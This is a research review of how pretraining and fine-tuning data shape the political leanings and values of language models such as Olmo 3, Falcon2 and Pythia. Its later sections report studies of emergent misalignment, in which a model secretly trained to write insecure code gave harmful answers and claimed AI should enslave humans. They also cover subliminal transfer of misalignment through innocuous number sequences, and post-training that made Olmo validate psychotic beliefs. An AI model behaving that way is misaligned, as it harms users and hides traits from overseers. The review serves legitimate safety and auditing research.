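Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared training data with the stances of the models trained on it. They chose three models whose mostly English training data are public and overlap as little as possible: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. Of the three, only Olmo 3 also has public SFT and DPO data.

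The researchers randomly sampled 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each dataset, excluding code and maths, and used all of the smaller DPO dataset. After they removed non-English texts, two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, classified the rest as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Texts with no political content counted as neutral.

| Dataset | Used for | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
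|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, most of pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci, SFT | Olmo 3, SFT | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci, DPO | Olmo 3, DPO | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

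Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by the most in the fine-tuning data. But only about 2.5% of the fine-tuning documents are political, compared with 5.4% in pretraining, and the pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, is more than a thousand times the size of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set. A small number of fine-tuning documents can still affect a model's leaning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one-sided answers that made up 2% of the training data shifted a model substantially.

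The ratios are less exact than they look. On 2,923 US news articles, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On documents from Dolma that people had labelled, it identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents could therefore be higher. False positives are a bigger concern, because the classifier gave 14% of the neutral news articles a political label. The rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, but even a 2% rate would account for nearly a third of the documents it labelled political in Dolma 3.

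Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the documents came from. Of the documents from outlets with a known leaning, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. This adds little evidence that the documents themselves lean left, since 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79%, lean left.

The SFT ratio may also partly reflect safety training. Stereotypes, discrimination and respect are among the common topics in the political SFT documents. A refusal to write a demeaning joke about immigrants could easily count as left-leaning, even if its author only wanted a polite assistant.

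### A correlation over eight issues

The researchers compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration, the environment, and law and order. GPT-5.4 mini classified each political document by whether it supported or opposed a policy. If $S$ documents support it and $O$ oppose it, the dataset's stance is $(S-O)/(S+O)$. In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.36.

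The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement appeared in six wordings with 12 instructions, and the researchers sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 per statement. They averaged the answers into a stance from −1 to 1 on each issue, then correlated the eight model stances with the eight data stances.

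| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after SFT | Dolci, SFT | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | Dolci, DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | Dolci, DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

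The average correlation is 0.88. Five of the seven rows come from one model family, and each correlation is based on only eight points. Pythia's result isn't statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers.

The correlations don't establish a cause, and the case that fine-tuning data is the cause is especially weak. Olmo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with its pretraining data before any fine-tuning. The rise to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning is well within the margin of error.

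All six datasets also lean the same way on every issue, so a model's stances will correlate with data it never trained on. Falcon2 shows this. Its correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, and RefinedWeb's correlation with the Pile is 0.997. These two numbers set a minimum for the correlation between Falcon2 and the Pile:

$$r \;\geq\; 0.88 \times 0.997 - \sqrt{(1-0.88^2)(1-0.997^2)} \;\approx\; 0.84$$

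Falcon2's stances must match the Pile, which isn't in its training data, nearly as well as they match the corpus that is. Likewise, Olmo 3's stances after SFT may fit Dolma 3 as well as they fit the SFT data. The paper reports only the matching pairs, so it can't rule this out.

A correlation can also hide an effect of fine-tuning, because it would stay the same if SFT doubled the strength of every stance. The SFT data were significantly more one-sided than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and the DPO data were on three. Olmo 3's stances changed in strength from stage to stage but not in direction. Pretraining may therefore have set the direction of the stances and fine-tuning strengthened them, but a base model's stances also look weak because it is bad at answering questions.

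### Before and after fine-tuning

That weakness complicates every comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, so its answers aren't evidence of its politics. The Llama 70B base model's probability of answering "yes" did vary across questions, but only slightly, with an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 9 points. After fine-tuning, the average was 50% and the standard deviation was 41 points, so the model now took definite sides.

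*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, based on earlier, mostly US-centred studies, that instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base models. Fine-tuning could produce this result by strengthening a preference the base model already had. If a base model gives the left-leaning answer a probability of 55% on every question, and fine-tuning raises this to 95%, the model will look much more left-wing.

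Fine-tuning can also make a model take sides less often. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they supported posts by politicians from around the world. The share of neutral answers rose from 3% in the base version to 22% in the fine-tuned one for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5% to 16% for Qwen 2.5 14B. The three developers used different pretraining data but their models shifted in the same direction, so fine-tuning probably caused the neutrality. Bhatia and colleagues' runs, which fine-tuned base models on a known dataset, WildChat, support the same conclusion.

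On other questions, fine-tuning shifts model families in different directions. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models choose between following a local custom and allowing a personal preference. For example, a guest at a dinner in India might want to start eating while the food is hot, although the custom is to wait for the host. Fine-tuned Llama allowed the preference much more often than its base version, and Qwen slightly more often. Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo moved towards the custom, Mistral the most.

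Borah and colleagues suggest that the developers' aims explain the difference, since Meta describes training Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety. They call this evidence correlational. The explanation is at best incomplete, because OLMo's developers also used preference data and their model shifted in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always affect this trade-off in the same way, but we can't tell from these shifts whether the differences come from the fine-tuning data or from how each base model responds to it.

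### Changing the pretraining text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives firmer evidence from an experiment on pretraining data. The researchers continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small early models, on six corpora of similar size. Each corpus contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. The researchers then scored the models on the Political Compass Test, whose social and economic scales run from −10 to 10.

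The models generally shifted toward the leaning of the corpus they were further trained on. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were small, though. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after news. Training on more text or making more passes over it did not push the model to an extreme. Because the partisan text was added after ordinary pretraining, the experiment may understate the effect of a leaning throughout the pretraining corpus.

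Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa on identical data for detecting hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. The right-leaning version did better on hate speech against White people, scoring 86.9 to the left-leaning version's 85.1. The gaps are small, but they suggest that a difference from pretraining can persist after identical fine-tuning.

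Such a lean can arise without anyone planning it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that governments already influence models through the media text that ends up in training data. Models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, although this particular comparison is correlational.

### Reward models start with leanings too

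Pretraining can also influence an assistant through the reward model, which is adapted from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each one a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier test of two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

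The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about something negative, such as the worst thing ever. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success", and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, such as "friends". On the negative versions, the pattern reversed. The word probabilities of the pretrained Gemma and Llama models differed in the same way. To find the words that separate two models most, the researchers used the score

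$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for a word and $q$ is Llama's. The first factor keeps out words that neither model would use. A word with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$ scores 0.63. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and a model built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. These runs started from instruction-tuned versions, so some of the inherited difference could come from Google's and Meta's fine-tuning, but the pretrained models show it too, which suggests that it began earlier.

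The difference may persist because few preference pairs contrast freedom with love, so the reward model learns little about that choice. If so, base models matter most for values that the preference data rarely contrast, possibly including justice. Christian and colleagues didn't train assistants with these reward models, so the effect on what users read is unknown.

### Crossing base models with datasets

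The best way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to fine-tune several base models on each of several datasets. For example, one could fine-tune two base models on each of two datasets and measure how often the four resulting assistants side with the tenant in a dispute with a landlord.

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 70% | 60% |
| Base model B | 45% | 35% |

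Changing the dataset moves the result by 10 points, and changing the base model moves it by 25. If model B had instead scored 35% with X and 45% with Y, the datasets would have had opposite effects on the two models, and giving the dataset and the base model fixed shares of the result would make no sense.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this design for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B separately on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds per combination. The biases of the 12 resulting models grouped more clearly by base model (0.104 on a scale from −1 to 1) than by dataset (0.028). Even 0.104 is weak grouping, but the same pattern appeared with Llama 2 and Mistral.

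Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied something closer to social values. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on each combination of two feedback datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The models had to choose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to honesty and to kindness. These two weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, but the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm. Here too, the starting models were already instruction-tuned.

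These results don't contradict the large effects of SFT on stances, because a dataset's effect depends on its contents. Two general instruction sets contain little that would change how a model reacts to survival rates. WildChat's many neutral answers, by contrast, made all four of Bhatia and colleagues' base models much more neutral on immigration. Pretraining therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of a model's leaning. It probably matters most where the fine-tuning data don't address an issue or are mixed on it, and much less where they consistently express one position.

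Crossing released models still can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, since OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. That would take base models that differ only in their pretraining text. Researchers could approximate this with less compute by using Olmo 3, whose data are open. They could continue its pretraining on two corpora, one with the existing political balance and one with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents, then fine-tune each resulting model separately on the original SFT set and on a balanced copy.

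## Tracing a change of values back to the training data

Retraining a model on a balanced corpus tests a cause that someone already suspects. But often a model's values change unexpectedly during training, and developers have to find out which data were responsible. Olmo 3 is a good model for studying this problem because its training data are open. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) followed Olmo 3's values through training and then tried to predict the changes from the data alone.

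### How Olmo 3's values changed

The researchers used a version of the value-conflict test by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues with 43,960 queries, each of which set two of 265 values against each other. A language model used the test's graded reference responses to rate each of Olmo's answers from 0 to 6 on both values, and the value with the higher rating won. For example, an answer rated 5 for "playfulness & humor" and 2 for "mental health sensitivity" counted as a win for playfulness. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the wins and losses into a score for each value.

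They tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after five stages of training: pretraining, SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and finally reinforcement learning. SFT on instructions and DPO changed the ranking most. Reinforcement learning changed it least, perhaps because its rewards came only from tasks with checkable answers.

Safety-related values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness", rose during SFT, which includes safety datasets. They fell again during DPO, while values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" rose. The researchers divided the values into safe and unsafe through an informal reading of the rankings, but other evidence supports that reading. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran DPO with Olmo 3's preference data on four Llama and Olmo models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the models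 became more willing to comply with harmful requests. The preference data are therefore a more likely cause than a peculiarity of one model.

### A general tendency to refuse

For some values, the reference response that most strongly supports them is a refusal. A model can show maximum respect for "intellectual property rights", for instance, by declining to help. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, and the top response for "protecting tenants" is to refuse. A model that has become more compliant in general will score lower on that value, even if it would still give a tenant the same advice as before.

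Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated reference responses that are refusals. Among the 12 commercial models in the original test, the Claude models ranked values with high refusal scores highly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them low. Much of the apparent difference between models across the 265 values could therefore reflect how readily each model refuses.

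The researchers then made a second version of the test, with queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't refuse and reference responses without refusals. Changes in values still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. Refusing may therefore be part of a broader caution that also affects how a model answers harmless requests. In their shorter paper on Olmo, Sun and colleagues attribute most of the change during DPO to the model refusing less. So the fall in "trauma responsiveness" is weak evidence that anything in the preference data discouraged sensitivity to trauma.

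### Which examples had the most influence

Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a behaviour. A common approach, the influence function, estimates how the behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_m)$$

Here $\phi$ measures the behaviour, such as how harmful a model's answers are, $w_m$ is how much example $z_m$ counts, and $\ell$ is the loss on that example. The score has a minus sign because training moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss. An example gets a high score if the step that lowers its loss also strengthens the behaviour. $H$ describes how the gradient of the total loss changes as the weights move, and its inverse corrects the estimate for that change.

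Calculating $H$ for a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers use approximations. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) scores training examples against a direction inside the model that represents a concept, instead of against individual test answers. A simple version performed about as well as standard influence functions and ran more than ten times faster.

Such scores are hard to check because nobody knows the true causes in a real corpus. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) therefore plants problematic examples in the data and measures how high an attribution method ranks them. Planted examples are probably easier to find than the causes of a change in values, which may be spread across thousands of examples that each contribute a little.

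Sun and colleagues also doubt that attribution is a sufficient explanation. After DPO, their Olmo model had learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The highest-scoring preference pair favoured complying over refusing, which seems to explain the change. But some pair would score highest for any behaviour, and the lowest-scoring pair here favoured refusing. Attribution doesn't explain why pairs like that one failed to prevent the change.

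### Predicting the change before training

For this reason, the researchers tried to predict the effect of a whole dataset. Their method uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while processing a text. For DPO it works as follows:

1. Run the chosen and the rejected answer of each pair through the model as it was before DPO, and subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one.
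2. Use the reference responses from the values test to find a direction in the same space for each value.
3. Project each pair's difference onto each value's direction, which measures how far the pair points towards that value.
4. Average the projections over the dataset and rank the values by the result.

In symbols, the prediction for value $k$ is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]\cdot v_k$$

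where $h$ stands for the activations, $v_k$ for the value's direction and $n$ for the number of pairs. For SFT, which has no rejected answers, the researchers subtract the activations for the answer that the model would have written itself.

The method predicts only how the changes in values will rank. If a dataset averages 0.5 for "luxury" and 0.3 for "trauma responsiveness", it predicts that luxury will gain more, or lose less, than trauma responsiveness. The positive averages don't mean that both will rise, because the directions may share a component that almost any dataset would match.

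For Olmo's DPO stage, the predicted and actual changes in 265 values had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. This is high, but the 265 predictions aren't independent. A method that detected only that the data discourage refusing could rank many of the values correctly, and Sun and colleagues think theirs mostly did this.

Sun and colleagues call their results on other models and datasets "somewhat inconclusive". Activations worked better for DPO, while embeddings from a separate language model worked better for SFT. The method failed for both of Olmo's SFT stages. It also failed for DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where Olmo became less safe even though the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that Olmo became less safe because even the chosen answers were much less safe than what it would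 have written. The simplified model of DPO with a single weight would also have wrongly predicted that Olmo would become safer, because it depends only on the contrast within each pair.

A 1% sample of a dataset gave much the same predictions as the full dataset. The values in these datasets seem to be spread widely enough for a small sample to capture them.

Bhalla and colleagues made a related prediction using a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to describe preference pairs. They grouped its features into clusters and measured how much more often each cluster appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They used this difference to predict how much the cluster's frequency in a Llama model's answers changed after DPO, and it accounted for 90% of the variation between clusters. They used prompts from the training data, so the match might be weaker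 on new questions.

When Bhalla and colleagues predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, the figure fell to 58%. Many of these kinds made up about 0.1% of the data, which they think is too little to cause a noticeable change. Predicting changes on a rare subject such as tenants' rights would probably be difficult for the same reason.

### Keeping one side of a dataset

Sun and colleagues also retrained models on parts of a dataset. Fine-tuning Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat made it safer than fine-tuning on all of WildChat, despite using fewer examples. Likewise, DPO on the less safe half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data made the model less safe than DPO on all of it. In both cases, the half they removed had been reducing the change in safety.

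The effect was asymmetrical. When the researchers kept only the half that opposed the overall change, the model's values moved less and the predictions got worse. They also trained Olmo on 16,000 pairs from its own DPO data, once with the original labels and once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The contrasts were equally large in both runs, but the swapped labels, which favoured refusing, changed the values more. The model had already learned caution during SFT, which seems to have been easier to reinforce than to reverse.

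These experiments come closer than any audit to showing how one side of a dataset affects a model. But they concern safety, which a model represents strongly and which affects many answers at once. Removing the less fair half of a dataset might have a much smaller effect.

Removing the suspect examples doesn't always remove the behavior. Bhalla and colleagues found pairs in Olmo 3's DPO data that encouraged fan fiction on questionable themes, and filtered them out. The trained model still showed some increase in such writing. They then found a likely source in the SFT data, a much larger group of similar examples whose effect DPO on other pairs may have reinforced.

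### Why a value's name predicts little

A developer who adds data for one value also needs to know which other values will change. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* reports the largest test of this so far. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, once with DPO and once with SFT. They then measured the effect on all 66 values in their list, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

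If $a$ is how often a model favoured a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ is how often it did so afterwards, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a\end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so $G$ is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 removes half of the original value, so $G$ is −0.5.

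The researchers tried to predict these side effects from how similar two values are. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between activations, recorded while a model processed answers for and against each value, reached 0.45, and the highest correlation possible for any such measure was 0.89. Even the best method therefore leaves most of the side effects unexplained, and the labels in an audit are close to written descriptions, the weaker predictor.

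Topic labels can be just as misleading. Ai2, which develops Olmo, traced several of Olmo 3's abilities to its pretraining data. Writing with a lot of dialogue and emotional language had a larger effect on social reasoning than on any other ability Ai2 tested. An audit that searched for texts about ethics or society would probably miss much of that writing.

### Emergent misalignment

The most dramatic side effects come from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answer contained a security flaw that it didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans.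 The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure after fine-tuning was about 50%.

Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The assistant's code was identical in both insecure datasets, so an audit of the answers alone couldn't have distinguished the harmful one from the harmless one. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent that the answers imply, which is malicious when the assistant secretly sabotages a user's program but not when it fulfils a teacher's request.

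The percentages don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers chose the questions. Misaligned answers were more common when a question asked for output in a code-like format, similar to the training data, and they were nearly absent in weaker models. Most of the datasets that produce the effect were at least partly generated by language models, so it is less certain how often natural data would cause it.

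Sun and colleagues later found the same effect when they compared three datasets of harmful advice on finance, medicine and sport. Inside a Llama model, the datasets pointed in nearly the same direction, although an audit by topic would separate them. The three models trained on them ended up with similar rankings of values.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether every bad example contributes equally to misalignment. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to general questions misaligned. They scored the examples with influence functions and with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. They then removed a fifth of the data in several ways and retrained the model 12 times for each.

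| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence scores thus identified differences that harmfulness ratings mostly missed, because how harmful an example looks is a different property from how much it changes a model. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly and influence scores did so less well, yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's ratings.

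Filtering was still a weak remedy. Removing the most influential fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place, and training on a random 5% was enough to produce the full effect. The scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, so a list of dangerous examples for Olmo would be less useful for Llama.

### Subliminal learning

Data can also pass on a trait without containing anything related to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.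 The researchers call this subliminal learning.

Misalignment can spread the same way. The researchers used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining sequences. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. About 8% of that student's answers were misaligned, compared with under 1% for the controls.

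The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student were built on the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect or cover students with a different base model from the teacher's, so the small leans that Liu and colleagues passed from Llama teachers to Qwen and OLMo students may need another explanation.

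Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small set of added ones, whose number depends on the LoRA's rank. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at very low or very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

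The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% when tested without one, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way for traits to spread. However, they tested harmless preferences in open-weight models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply to the misalignment results.

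Data that pass screening can still shift a model's values. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such shifts before training the model on the data. They averaged the activations for the training examples and added the average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3 14B named each target as its favourite.

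| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The prediction was close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Ordinary data also lowered the model's preference for New York, so fine-tuning itself probably caused that drop. As Sun and colleagues point out, the method also works only if someone already knows which question to ask. A developer who didn't think to ask about presidents would have missed the largest shift.

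### What an audit can establish

An audit by topic or label can show what a dataset contains and lacks. If it compares chosen with rejected answers, it can also predict broad changes, such as more formatting or fewer refusals, fairly well. Bhalla and colleagues' count of features was an audit of this kind, and it predicted the common changes well.

The effect of a dataset also depends on the model. The chosen answers in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data would look like safety training to any auditor, but training on them made Olmo less safe because Olmo's own answers were already safer. An auditor could have predicted this only by comparing the two sets of answers. By the same reasoning, the 1.76% share of justice that Obi and colleagues found in HH-RLHF could be harmless for a model that already gives tenants good advice, and a larger share could do harm if the added advice were worse than the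 model's own.

An audit also can't prove that a dataset is harmless. The insecure code looked the same whether or not it made a model malicious, and the number sequences contained no opinions to label. In such cases, the data's origin may be more informative than its content, and Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine which models produced the training data.

A developer who wants to know how a dataset will affect a model's advice for tenants could start with a check that takes little compute. They would collect good and bad answers to tenants' questions, use the model's activations on these answers to find a direction, and see how a sample of the dataset ranks on it compared with other values. If the ranking looked worrying, they could retrain without the suspect examples to see whether those examples matter.
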